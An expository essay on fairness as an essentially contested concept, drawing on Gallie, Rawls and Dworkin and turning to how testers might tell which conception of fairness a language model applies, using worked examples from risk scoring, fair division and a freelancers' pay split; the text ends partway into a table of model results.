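# Which concept of fairness a language model uses, and whether it uses a determinate one

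## What it means for a value word to be contested

Fairness is one of the main standards people use to judge how others divide money, work, credit and blame. Nearly everyone accepts this standard, but people disagree about what it requires. Philosophers call such concepts contested, and include justice, democracy and art among them. Language models use the word "fair" as readily as people do, in advice about wages, inheritances and exam marks.

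Two freelancers finish a joint job that pays $9,000. One did two thirds of the work and says a fair split is $6,000 to $3,000. Her partner says they took the job on together and neither could have delivered it alone, so a fair split is $4,500 each. They agree about the hours and the arithmetic, but they use "fair" for different standards, and no division of the money satisfies both. If they ask a language model and it answers that $6,000 to $3,000 would be fair, "fair" in that answer could stand for the first freelancer's standard, for another standard that happens to give the same figure, or for no definite standard.

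### Gallie's seven conditions

The idea of an essentially contested concept comes from Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). People who dispute whether a picture is painted in oil or tempera agree on what those words mean and can settle the question by examining the paint, but people who dispute whether it is a work of art don't agree on what "work of art" means. Gallie argued that the proper use of some concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He thought that respectable arguments sustain these disputes without settling them, and that the disputes are not disguised clashes of interest or philosophical muddles.

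Gallie illustrates a contested concept with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, that has no points and no referee. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters call their own team the champions while trying to convert everyone else to their idea of good play. Gallie drew seven conditions for a contested concept from this example, and "fair" meets some of them better than others.

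1. The concept must be appraisive, so that applying it credits something with a valued achievement. "Fair" passes, if a little oddly, since people often call a split fair when they only mean that it wrongs nobody.
2. The achievement must be internally complex, while the credit goes to the whole. A fair split of the $9,000 may involve the hours, what the two promised each other, how they reached the decision and how badly each needs the money. "Fair" is a single verdict on all of that.
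3. People must be able to describe the achievement in rival ways, by ranking its parts differently, with nothing absurd in any of the rankings. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, but a team can put speed first. For social justice Gallie saw only two descriptions in popular use. On one, the deserving get their due; on the other, people cooperate to produce what a worthwhile life needs and share it among all who cooperate. The freelancers stand fairly close to these two. Economists' formal criteria for dividing goods add several more, so "fair" passes easily.
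4. The concept must be open, meaning that new circumstances can modify it in ways that nobody can lay down beforehand. No idea of fair pay for musicians that was current in 1956 settled how a streaming service should pay them.
5. Each party must know that others contest its use, and must have some grasp of the criteria they go by. Adults arguing over money mostly meet this condition, and a five-year-old shouting "no fair" mostly doesn't. It is a condition on the users of a word more than on the word, which makes it awkward for language models. A model can recite the case against its own verdict; whether it maintains the verdict *against* anyone is much less clear.
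6. All the rival uses must descend from an exemplar whose authority every party accepts. For democracy Gallie pointed to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Fairness has no founding revolution. The best candidate is probably the stock of cases that children learn first (taking turns, cutting the cake), and that is thin.
7. It must be plausible that continuous competition among the rivals keeps the exemplar's achievement alive and develops it as well as circumstances allow. For fairness this is a guess. Gallie called his own defence on this point "conditional in the extreme", and he asked whether competition over the word "democracy" was not more likely to fan the flames of conflict.

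"Fair" meets the first four conditions well, usually meets the fifth, and meets the last two loosely at best. Gallie did not claim a perfect fit for his own examples either. But he added the exemplar and competition conditions because he thought that without them, nothing distinguishes a contested concept from a confused one. Pennanen's dissertation *Essentially Contested Concepts* (2021) sorts the seven conditions into semantic ones, about what words mean, and pragmatic ones, about what speakers do with them. This distinction is useful for testing models because a tester can look for rival weightings in a model's verdicts, but verdicts alone give little evidence on whether the model is a party to the dispute.

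### Concept and conception

If the freelancers mean incompatible things, we need to explain why they are still arguing about the same subject. The standard explanation comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished in *A Theory of Justice* between the concept of justice, which the disputants share, and their various conceptions of it. Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, quotes Rawls's definition of the concept, under which institutions are just when they make "no arbitrary distinctions" between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims to the advantages of social life. Rawls deliberately left "arbitrary" and "proper" open. A conception is an account of which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper, and a follower of Rawls and a utilitarian will give different accounts.

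The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the same distinction for fairness in a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books. He imagined telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He would have examples in mind, but he would not accept that his meaning was limited to them. He would expect the children to apply the instruction to situations he had never thought about. If one of them convinced him that something he had considered fair was unfair, he would say that the instruction had covered that case all along. He had meant the concept of fairness, and his own conception was only his theory of what fairness requires.

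Dworkin then described a group whose members believe that acts can have a special moral defect, unfairness, which consists in wrongly dividing benefits and burdens or wrongly giving praise and blame. The members agree on a great many standard cases and use them as benchmarks for judging harder ones. That is enough for the group to have a concept of unfairness. Its members may still disagree about many of the harder cases because each has, or acts on, a different conception of unfairness, meaning a theory of why the standard cases are unfair.

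The freelancers are an example. Both would call it unfair if one of them kept the whole $9,000 merely because the client had paid it into her account. She would say that keeping it ignores her partner's work, and he would say that it ignores his equal standing in the job. They reach the same verdict for different reasons, so they could disagree if the case changed. A model's good record on easy cases is therefore weak evidence of which conception of fairness it uses, because every serious conception leads to the same answers in those cases.

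Dworkin pointed out that telling someone to decide hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism gives them a conception to follow, while telling them to act fairly makes them responsible for developing one. They are still not free to do as they like, because the speaker assumes that some conceptions are better than others. A user who tells a model to "be fair" gives it the second kind of instruction, so whatever conception shapes the answer comes from somewhere else.

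### Ambiguity, polysemy, vagueness and context

A word's meaning can be unsettled in ways other than being contested, and a tester who mistakes one of these for contestedness will misread the results. Durant's *Seeing sense* treats polysemy, vagueness and contestability as separate kinds of indeterminacy in legal vocabulary, with "law" as its extended example. A test of a language model also needs to separate out ambiguity and context-sensitivity.

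"Bank" is ambiguous. If two people disagree about whether the bank is muddy, and one means a riverbank and the other a lender, they stop disagreeing as soon as they notice they mean different things. "Fair" also has unrelated senses, such as an event with rides. A tester has to remove these uses from the data, especially when looking inside a network for whatever responds to the word.

Polysemy is subtler because the senses are related. "Law" can mean a single statute or a whole legal system. "Fair" can describe a procedure or the shares it produces, so a model that approves of a coin toss but disapproves of the resulting split may be using two related senses, and both answers may fit one conception. Brun warns of a form that is harder to notice, in which one word covers both a general idea and a particular version of it. "Justice" can name what all theories of justice are about or what Rawls's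 theory recommends.

A vague word, such as "bald", has borderline cases, but nobody holds a rival theory of baldness. The freelancers are $1,500 apart on an ordinary job with an ordinary invoice, which isn't a borderline case. Gallie called contested concepts "persistently vague", but by that he meant what he elsewhere called openness. Dworkin came to think it was a mistake to call them vague. He argued that the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment is vague only if one reads it as a botched attempt to lay down a particular conception of cruelty. If one reads it as an appeal to the concept of cruelty, more detail would not make it more precise. Vagueness should make a model's answers waver near a boundary and hold steady elsewhere, whereas two conceptions could each give a steady answer in the middle of the range, with the two answers far apart.

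Context-sensitivity is the most likely of these to mislead a tester. Brun's example is "unusual punishment", which refers to different practices in different times and communities, so two speakers a century apart can apply it differently and both be right. Suppose a model recommends equal shares for siblings and shares by hours worked for contractors. It may be using one conception of fairness in which the relationship between the parties counts as a reason, or two conceptions, one triggered by the word "sibling" and the other by "contractor". The verdicts would be the same in both cases. It helps to vary things that no conception could count as a reason, such as the order of the options or the phrasing of the question, and check whether the verdict changes.

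### Objections to the whole idea

One complaint is that "essentially" adds nothing to "contested". *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, by Väyrynen, reports about 184,000 Google Scholar results for "essentially contested concept", covering even "stakeholder" and "medicine", and cites Jeremy Waldron's observation that law reviews use the phrase for anything hotly disputed with no resolution in sight. Väyrynen's own, more fundamental argument is that a word can have the complexity, rival descriptions and openness that Gallie wanted without being a value word. His example is "painful". Whether a day of long, mild pain is more painful than a day of short, intense pains depends on how one weighs duration against intensity. Different weightings are coherent, and a new context can shift them in ways that nobody could have prescribed. Yet Väyrynen argues that "painful" is not a value word,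 since someone who denies that a painful experience is thereby bad may be mistaken but has not misunderstood the word. On his account, Gallie's features can come simply from a word's having several dimensions that somebody has to weigh. Pennanen reports that attempts to make a firm case for the existence of essentially contested concepts have arguably failed.

A decent defence of the word "essentially" is that it can mark disagreement at the centre of a word's use, as with "fair", rather than at the edges, as with "bald". Gallie also answered the suspicion that a dispute without a final verdict cannot be rational. A good argument from one side can convert a waverer, and firm opponents can still feel they have to answer it, so it has a kind of logical force even if universal agreement never comes. The claim that such disputes can *never* end is harder to defend, and Väyrynen denies that essential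 contestability implies it. Testing a model doesn't require that claim, because it is enough that competent speakers now apply rival standards to ordinary cases.

A more damaging objection is that the disputants are talking past each other. In Gallie's bowling example, perhaps one team is simply trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they only imagine that they are competing for one title. Likewise, the freelancers might have two concepts, fair-by-work and fair-by-heads, that share one word. Gallie replied that the teams are rivals because each learned its style from the same admired exemplar and claims to carry it on. The exemplar for fairness is so thin that Dworkin's benchmarks answer the objection better. A rough test is to replace "fair" with the two new terms. Separating the senses of "bank" ends an argument that rests on confusing them, but the freelancers can agree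 that $6,000 is fair-by-work and $4,500 is fair-by-heads and still disagree about which amount they owe each other. A sceptic can answer that they are now arguing about what to do with the money and no longer about fairness. That may be so, but settling what people owe each other is most of what they use the word for, and the sceptic still has to explain why both freelancers used it.

Brun accepts that people can disagree without talking past each other, but he doubts that a fixed core concept explains this. He grants that the picture of one stable concept with competing conceptions built around it works for cases like enfranchisement, where everyone agrees that the enfranchised are those with voting rights and argues only about who should have them. In other cases, people disagree about the core itself. Theorists of freedom disagree about its logical form, that is, whether someone is simply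 free, free from something, or free from something to do something. Some of Rawls's critics rejected his definition of justice outright in favour of the traditional one, giving each their due. Brun thinks Rawls's definition was a proposal for how to use the word rather than a description of how people use it. Rawls arrived at it while building his own theory, so it is a poor candidate for what all sides had in common from the start.

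Brun replaces the core with a shared starting point. On his account, theorists start from commitments, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, and look for principles that account for them. Where commitments and principles conflict, theorists adjust one or the other until they fit, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Two people can start from the same commitments and end up with different theories, and even different concepts, because they met the conflicts in a different order or one gave simplicity more weight. They are not talking past each other so long as their starting points were close enough. Brun's test for this, borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is whether each can correctly predict how the other will use the word in most simple, ordinary cases.

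A defender of the older picture can accept some of Brun's points and keep most of the picture. Brun says he does not mean them as a refutation, and they count more against Rawls, who offered a definition, than against Dworkin, whose group is held together largely by its standard cases and is already close to a shared starting point. Pennanen goes further than Brun and gives up on explaining these disputes by the structure of any single concept. He identifies essentially contested concepts by their function, that is, by how people use them to persuade one another where reasonable people disagree.

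Brun's version is the more convenient one for language models because the Carnap test applies to them directly. If people can predict a model's use of "fair" in most simple cases, then the model and its users have a shared starting point. The test doesn't show how the model uses the word in other cases.

### What a test of a model could find

A language model learns the word "fair" from examples rather than from a definition. Developers first train a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. The network thus picks up "fair" from the sentences of people who do not share a conception of fairness, including judges, trade unionists, economists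 and sports fans. In later stages, developers train the network on sample answers and on comparisons in which people, or another model following written guidelines, choose the better of two answers. This training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. A rater who prefers the answer that splits the $9,000 by hours passes on part of a conception, usually without stating one. Neither stage requires anyone to decide which conception the model should end up with, so the result has to be investigated.

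Investigators are trying to identify the model's operative conception of fairness, the one that best explains its verdicts and choices, regardless of the definition it gives when asked. There are four main possibilities.

A model might have a single conception of fairness, such as division by contribution. It would then recommend a split of $6,000 to $3,000 for the freelancers and shares by contribution in every similar case, however the case was worded and even when people who favour equal shares would object.

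The model might instead switch between conceptions of fairness depending on the context. For example, it might divide shares by contribution when the prompt reads like a business letter, and equally when it reads like a message to a friend. Each answer would look principled by itself. The evidence for switching is that the verdict changes even though no fact that a conception of fairness could treat as relevant has changed.

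A model might also blend the two conceptions. Asked about the freelancers, it might propose $5,250 to $3,750, halfway between the two claims, and keep giving verdicts within a single context that neither conception alone explains. Blending is easy to confuse with having a single conception that the tester didn't list, since a person can sincerely believe that effort and equality both count and that fairness requires the halfway split. Telling these apart takes many cases, enough to show whether the model weights effort and equality consistently. Averaging the results can also hide whether a model blends, because a model that answers $6,000 half the time and $4,500 the other half has the same average as one that always answers $5,250.

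The last possibility is that the model has only the shared general concept. It would get the standard cases right, such as condemning the partner who keeps everything, and give a sensible list of the considerations on each side. But its verdicts on the cases that divide people would not follow any single conception or a mixture of several. The children in Dworkin's example start out in roughly this position, and he expects them to develop a conception of their own. A model that never develops one might still mean something definite by "fair" if a word can get its meaning from the community that uses it, and not only from an individual's habits.

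## Stating the rival conceptions and finding cases that separate them

If the two freelancers had each done half the work, equal shares and shares by contribution would both have come to $4,500. Even a thousand recommendations of $4,500 would then not be evidence for one conception over the other. A tester needs separating cases, in which two conceptions give different verdicts.

Building a case that separates rival conceptions of fairness requires stating them precisely. "She should get more because she worked more" is a good reason, but we can't check a model's figure against it without knowing how much more she should get. Researchers have stated these conceptions most exactly for predictions about groups of people and for the division of goods. The debate over equality, desert, need and fair procedure is older and less precise, but closer to the freelancers' disagreement.

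### Decisions about groups

Some American courts use risk assessment instruments, which score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica concluded that one of these, COMPAS, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, and that the disparity ProPublica found followed from this equal reliability because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

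The dispute involves three criteria. Each requires some rate to be the same in both groups.

- **Demographic parity**: the instrument flags the same proportion of each group as high risk.
- **Equal error rates**: the false positive rate (FPR) is the same in both groups, and so is the false negative rate (FNR). The FPR is the share of people who will not reoffend whom the instrument wrongly flags. The FNR is the share of people who will reoffend whom it misses.
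- **Predictive parity**: the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, is the same in both groups.

These rates constrain one another. Let p be a group's base rate, the proportion of its members who will reoffend. The instrument catches a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so correct flags cover p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; at a PPV of 0.8, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged people as a proportion of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the proportion who will not reoffend, gives Chouldechova's identity:

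FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right side of the equation. So if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too.

Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of reoffending of 50% (group A) and 20% (group B), and an instrument has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. In group A, it flags 40 of the 50 future reoffenders. Those 40 are 80% of its flags, so it flags 50 people in total. The other 10 are among the 50 people who will not reoffend, which makes the false positive rate 20%. In group B, it flags 16 of the 20 future reoffenders and 4 of the 80 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 5%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Demographic parity also fails,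 since the instrument flags 50 people in group A and 20 in group B.

Other hypothetical instruments, applied to the same 200 people, satisfy different criteria. Each pair in the table gives the figure for group A first, then the figure for group B.

| Instrument | People flagged | Correct flags | PPV | FPR | FNR | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 20 | 40, 16 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 20%, 20% | Predictive parity |
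| 2 | 50, 32 | 40, 16 | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | Equal error rates |
| 3 | 40, 40 | 32, 16 | 80%, 40% | 16%, 30% | 36%, 20% | Demographic parity |
| 4 | 25, 25 | 20, 20 | 80%, 80% | 10%, 6% | 60%, 0% | Demographic and predictive parity |

Instruments 1 to 3 each satisfy exactly one criterion, so a model's choice among them is informative. Instrument 4 shows that demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold when base rates differ, but it misses 30 of the 50 future reoffenders in group A and none in group B.

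Equal error rates are harder to combine with the other criteria. If base rates differ, equal error rates are compatible with predictive parity only when the instrument makes no false positives, so that PPV is 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups. They are compatible with demographic parity only when the instrument flags future reoffenders and everyone else at the same rate, and so predicts no better than chance. A perfect instrument would satisfy predictive parity but violate demographic parity, because it would flag 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. When base rates are equal, the identity no longer implies a conflict.

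Many instruments give a probability, and someone else decides whom to flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for these instruments. Their counterpart to predictive parity is calibration within groups, which requires, for example, that three in ten of the people in each group who score 0.3 turn out to reoffend. Their counterpart to equal error rates is a pair of balance conditions, which require the two groups to have the same average score among people who go on to reoffend, and the same average score among people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

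Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If future reoffenders have an average score of y and everyone else has an average score of x, then p = py + (1 − p)x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Two different values of p can satisfy the equation with the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that an instrument can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

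Hiring is a better setting than the courtroom for testing all three criteria on a model. Chouldechova set demographic parity aside because it is hard to justify for predicting reoffending, though it suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require proportional numbers. A model that rejects demographic parity in a bail case may only be agreeing with nearly everyone. When the case is about shortlisting job applicants, each criterion has serious defenders. But being shortlisted is a benefit, while being flagged as a likely reoffender is a harm, so the people with a grievance are now the good applicants whom the instrument missed. A tester has to allow for this difference when comparing a model's answers across the two settings.

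### Dividing goods

Fair division theory starts with a number for how much each person values each good. In the standard version, a person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the goods in it. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, a survey by Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), sets out most of the fairness criteria in use.

- **Envy-freeness (EF)**: no one values another person's bundle above their own.
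- **Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1)**: any envy disappears when one item is removed from the envied bundle.
- **Proportionality (PROP)**: each of n people receives at least 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation.
- **Maximin share**: each person receives at least as much as they could guarantee themselves by sorting the goods into n bundles and taking the worst one.
- **Equitability (EQ)**: the gap in satisfaction between the best-off and the worst-off person is as small as possible.
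- **Maximin**: the worst-off person is as well off as possible.
- **Social welfare**: the sum of everyone's satisfaction is as large as possible. Most writers treat this as a measure of efficiency and not of fairness, but it is a rival that a tester has to rule out.

Maximin and the maximin share are easy to confuse. Maximin compares people with one another, while the maximin share compares what each person gets with what they could have secured by dividing the goods themselves and receiving the least valuable share. For example, someone who cuts a cake and expects to get the smaller slice will cut it evenly.

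*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fairness criteria that compare people's bundles from criteria that set a threshold. Checking for envy requires seeing the other bundles, whereas someone checking for a proportional share only needs to know their own bundle and what all the items are worth to them. A prompt that describes only one person's bundle therefore can't test for envy-freeness.

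Some of these criteria entail others, which limits the cases that can separate them. If a division leaves nothing out and you value no bundle above your own, yours is worth at least the average to you, so a complete envy-free division is also proportional. Proportionality in turn guarantees the maximin share, because the worst of n bundles can't be worth more than the average. So a model's approval of a complete envy-free division is consistent with all three criteria.

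The reverse entailments don't hold in general, but envy-freeness and proportionality are equivalent when there are two people and all the goods are allocated, because someone who values their own share at half the total or more can't value the other share at more than half. Amanatidis and colleagues give an example with three people and four goods, in which each person values all the goods together at 30. The first person gets one good that she values at 10, the second gets two goods that he values at 5 each, and the third gets one good that she values at 10. The division is proportional because each person values their own share at a third of the total. But the first person values the second person's two goods at 12, so she envies him.

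In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) constructed an even smaller case to offer to models as a menu of options. It has two people and three goods, and it separates four of the criteria. Call the people Ana and Ben, and the goods a lamp, a rug and a clock. Ana values the lamp at 45, the rug at 20 and the clock at 35. Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Criterion that selects it |
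|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Rug | 45 | 40 | EF |
| Clock | Lamp | 35 | 35 | EQ |
| Lamp | Rug and clock | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| Lamp and clock | Rug | 80 | 40 | Social welfare |

In the first row each person has their favourite, so neither envies the other. Nobody gets the clock, because giving it to either person would make the other envious. If Ben got it, Ana would value his bundle at 55 and her own at 45. If Ana got it, Ben would value her bundle at 60 and his own at 40. The second row closes the gap between them, but it leaves the rug unused and Ana wishing she had the lamp. In the third row the worse-off person has 45, which is the most any division can give whoever is worse off. The fourth row gives each good to the person who values it more, for a total of 120.

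The other three criteria are less useful for telling these divisions apart. No division is proportional, because each person needs two goods to reach 50 and there are only three. All four rows satisfy EF1, so a verdict on any of them can't show whether a model uses it. Every row except the equitable one gives both people at least their maximin shares, which are 45 for Ana and 40 for Ben.

The envy-free and equitable rows also introduce a confound, because both throw away something that both people want. A model might avoid them because of that waste, even if it gives weight to envy or inequality. Giving nobody anything would also satisfy both criteria as Hosseini and Khanna define them, though hardly anyone who cares about equality has that outcome in mind.

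Cutting a cake avoids the problem because no cake is thrown away under either idea of fairness. Nautilus explains why meeting one idea of fairness need not meet another, using the procedure in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Ana likes both equally, and Ben cares only for chocolate. Ana cuts between the flavours and Ben takes the chocolate. Neither envies the other, but Ben has everything he wanted and Ana has half of what she wanted. Equitability would require Ben to give Ana a third of the chocolate, which would leave each of them with two thirds of what they wanted.

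Changing the scale of one person's values separates the criteria in another way. Equitability, maximin and social welfare depend on comparisons between Ana's values and Ben's, while envy-freeness, proportionality and the maximin share use each person's values separately. If Ben's values are doubled to 70, 80 and 50, their proportions don't change, so the same divisions satisfy these last three criteria as before. But giving Ana the lamp and clock and Ben the rug now yields 80 each, which is both the equitable and the maximin division, and social welfare is now highest if Ben gets everything. If a model's choice changes when only Ben's scale has changed, the model is probably comparing satisfaction between people.

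These criteria don't always conflict. If Ana wanted only the lamp, Ben wanted only the rug and they wanted them equally, giving each what they wanted would satisfy all seven. Conflicts come from overlapping wants and from goods that can't be split. The simplest example in Amanatidis and colleagues is one good that two people want. Whoever goes without has less than half and envies the other, so envy-freeness and proportionality are both impossible. EF1 is still satisfied, because removing the good from the other person's share would end the envy, but it is satisfied even when the good is as valuable as a house. The usual remedy is to draw lots, which makes the division fair in expectation. One person still ends up with nothing, so any fairness is in the procedure.

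### Equality, desert, need and procedure

The criteria for dividing goods start from what people want. They ignore who did the work and who is short of money, and Han and colleagues say explicitly that need and merit fall outside the set they study. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) starts from a principle that the rivals can share, the equal treatment of equals. Two people should get the same share unless they differ in a way that justifies unequal shares. People disagree about which differences count. Yaari and Bar-Hillel collected these from the philosophical literature: needs, tastes, beliefs, endowments, contribution (with effort and productivity), and rights or legitimate claims.

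Desert is not a separate item on that list because the word comes close to meaning "whatever justifies an unequal share". A tester who asks whether a model divides by desert therefore has to specify what makes someone deserving. In the freelancers' case, it is contribution, measured by work done.

Four conceptions can then give definite figures:

- **Equality**: everyone receives the same amount.
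- **Desert**: shares stand in the same ratio as contributions. Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, quotes a general rule of this form, under which the ratio of two people's rewards should match the ratio of their standing on some relevant scale.
- **Need**: everyone receives what they need. Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, define a looser version, in which everyone receives at least that much, and a strict one, in which everyone receives exactly that much. They call these equity and strict equity. Social psychologists often use "equity" for shares in proportion to contribution, so a question to a model about what is "equitable" could have either answer.
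- **Fair procedure**: a division is fair if it results from a fair way of deciding, whatever the figures turn out to be.

The $9,000 job can separate all four conceptions if we add a few details. She did two thirds of the work. This month he needs $5,500 to cover his bills and she needs $3,500. Before they started, they agreed that each would secretly write down a proposed split and that a coin toss would decide between the two. She won the toss, and her proposal gives her $7,200.

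| Conception | Her share | His share |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Desert | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Need | $3,500 | $5,500 |
| Fair procedure | $7,200 | $1,800 |

With the figures in the table, the midpoint between any two conceptions differs from all four answers. If she had needed $3,000 and he had needed $6,000, the midpoint between need and desert would have been $4,500 each, and a model that averaged those two would have given the same answer as one that divided the money equally.

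Fair procedure needs a second kind of test because it concerns how the figures were reached. A tester can keep the $7,200 fixed and change the history, for example by supposing that she tossed the coin alone and phoned him with the result. Nobody's hours or bills have changed, so someone who judges only by equality, desert or need has no reason to change their verdict, but someone who judges by procedure does.

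Equality and desert conflict whenever contributions are unequal, no matter how much money there is. If need only sets a minimum, a case separates it from the others only when money is short. Had the job paid $11,000, equal shares of $5,500 would have covered both people's needs, and at $16,500 even a third of the money would have covered his. On the strict version of need, having more than you need also counts against a division, so the money doesn't have to be short. Fair procedure conflicts with the other three only when it happens to produce figures that are unfair by their standards. Two sealed proposals of $4,500 each, for example, would also have satisfied equality.

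If a language model recommends "equal shares" without specifying whether the shares are per family or per child, its recommendation doesn't settle which families should get more. Mendez and Kampik use the example of Australia's Child Care Subsidy, which cost 3.89 billion Australian dollars in the last quarter of 2024 and went to 1,016,920 families with 1,447,460 children. Dividing that budget equally among families gives each about $1,275 a month. Dividing it equally among children gives about $896 per child, so a family with two children would get nearly $1,800 and a family with one child would get less than under the per-family split. The actual scheme pays 90% of the cost of care for families with incomes up to $83,280 and a smaller percentage above that, falling to zero at $533,280. In Mendez and Kampik's model of it, a couple with one child can receive up to $1,543 a month.

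### What a formula leaves out

Even if a model's verdicts matched one of these formulas exactly, we might still not know its whole conception of fairness. Chouldechova cautions that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and that an instrument can meet a formal criterion and still cause unfair harm, depending on how and where people use it.

Calibration is a good example. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how someone can make a risk score appear calibrated by ignoring information, and connects this with redlining, the historical practice of denying credit to whole districts. A lender might score applicants only by neighbourhood. If people of both races in each neighbourhood repay at the same rate, the score is calibrated, but a prosperous applicant in a poor neighbourhood gets the same bad score as their neighbours. Someone who says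 that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone would probably still object. Their conception of fairness must then include something more, perhaps that a lender should use what it can easily find out about the applicant.

The formulas also treat the recorded outcomes as accurate. Courts mostly learn of reoffending through arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the base rates in the data will differ even though the behaviour does not, and the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity will seem to result from differences between the groups when it results partly from policing.

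In her experiments, Bar-Hillel asked people to divide 12 grapefruit justly between Jones and Smith, and varied how the two men differed. Suppose Jones benefits twice as much from each grapefruit as Smith does. Giving Jones 4 and Smith 8 benefits them equally, while giving Jones all 12 produces the largest total benefit. When the benefit was a matter of need, people gave the larger share to the man who benefited less from each grapefruit. When it was a matter of pleasure, those who took the difference into account gave more to the man who benefited more from each.

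The numbers can be identical in the two versions, so no formula that uses only the numbers can fit both sets of answers. People may still have been applying a single conception in both, one that holds that unmet need gives a person a claim on others and a weaker taste for grapefruit does not. The example of the lamp, the rug and the clock is ambiguous in this respect, because it doesn't indicate whether Ana's 45 is a need or a pleasure, and a model may read it either way. A tester can find out how the model reads it by running the same numbers under both descriptions.

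## Testing whether a model can tell the conceptions apart when they are named

A tester with a good separating case can ask a model about the conceptions by name. She can ask what dividing by need means, show the model a split of the $9,000 and ask which conception it follows, or tell the model to divide the money by need and check the figures. These tasks test three abilities, any of which a model can have without the others: stating a definition, recognising which definition a verdict rests on, and applying a named definition to a new case.

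### What each ability would show

Stating a definition is the easiest of the three for a language model. Textbooks define proportionality in much the same words, so a correct definition shows little more than that the model has learned the wording. It is particularly weak evidence about ordinary use, because people who call a split fair seldom consult a definition first, and many couldn't give one. Someone can also know a definition and apply it badly, as when a law student recites the test for negligence but misjudges the cases in an exam. A model that fails to define a term might still handle the idea well under another name.

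In *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024, later revised), Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues asked GPT-5 what share of New York's police stops should involve black people if the stops were to be fair. It answered 23%, to match their share of the city's population, which is demographic parity. When asked what makes recruitment fair, it answered that race and gender should have no causal influence on who gets the job. A recruiter who follows that rule can end up with any racial mix, so the two answers express rival conceptions of fairness. Chhikara and colleagues took the answers as a sign that models can invoke formal ideas of fairness, but left open whether models can apply them consistently.

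Recognising a conception means matching a verdict to the idea that supports it. Given the facts of the job and a split of $3,500 for her and $5,500 for him, the model should pick need. Success would show that it can tell the conceptions apart in other people's judgments. The description must not give the answer away, and "he gets more because of his bills" very nearly does. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) ran a broad version of this test in *ValueBench*, using 44 psychological questionnaires. They asked models which value lay behind a statement and whether two values were related. With enough context and careful prompts, the models' answers matched established theories more than 80% of the time. But the questionnaires cover 453 values, including sociability and hedonism, so the result is little evidence that models can tell two ideas of fairness apart.

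Applying a named conception is the hardest test to fake because the model has to work out what a definition implies for facts it hasn't met before. A model that fails may have misunderstood the conception, misread the case or got the sums wrong. A tester can narrow down the cause by giving the model the same case with a formula and no mention of fairness.

Even if a model applies a named conception perfectly, this shows only that it can use that conception on request. A tax accountant can apply a code she considers unjust, and the conception a model uses when none is named may likewise differ from the one it was told to apply. Failure is more informative. If a model can't divide money by contribution when told to, its unprompted recommendation of a $6,000 to $3,000 split needs an explanation other than that it favours desert.

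### Rawls, Nozick and a council of triangles

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tested whether models can apply two political theories that disagree about what justice requires. Rawls's theory allows inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Robert Nozick, a libertarian, held that a distribution is just if people acquired and transferred their holdings justly, however unequal the result.

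The test case was a world of sentient two-dimensional shapes. The fewer angles a shape has, the more easily it can join the Highest Council, and no shape chooses its number of angles. In separate runs, the prompt asked how to make this world just according to Rawls and according to Nozick. The case separates the two views reasonably well, because a follower of Rawls has to justify or offset the triangles' unearned advantage, while for Nozick unequal access to the council is not an injustice by itself.

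Asghari and Biały chose seven models, most of which were among the leading ones in December 2024. They first checked that the models had encountered the two philosophers' work in training, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. In the four models they could measure, famous passages by both men scored between 2 and 14, compared with about 1 for the opening of the US Declaration of Independence and more than 100 for a colleague's remark. They then graded the models' answers much as they would grade students' essays.

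| Model | Recalls Rawls | Applies Rawls | Recalls Nozick | Applies Nozick |
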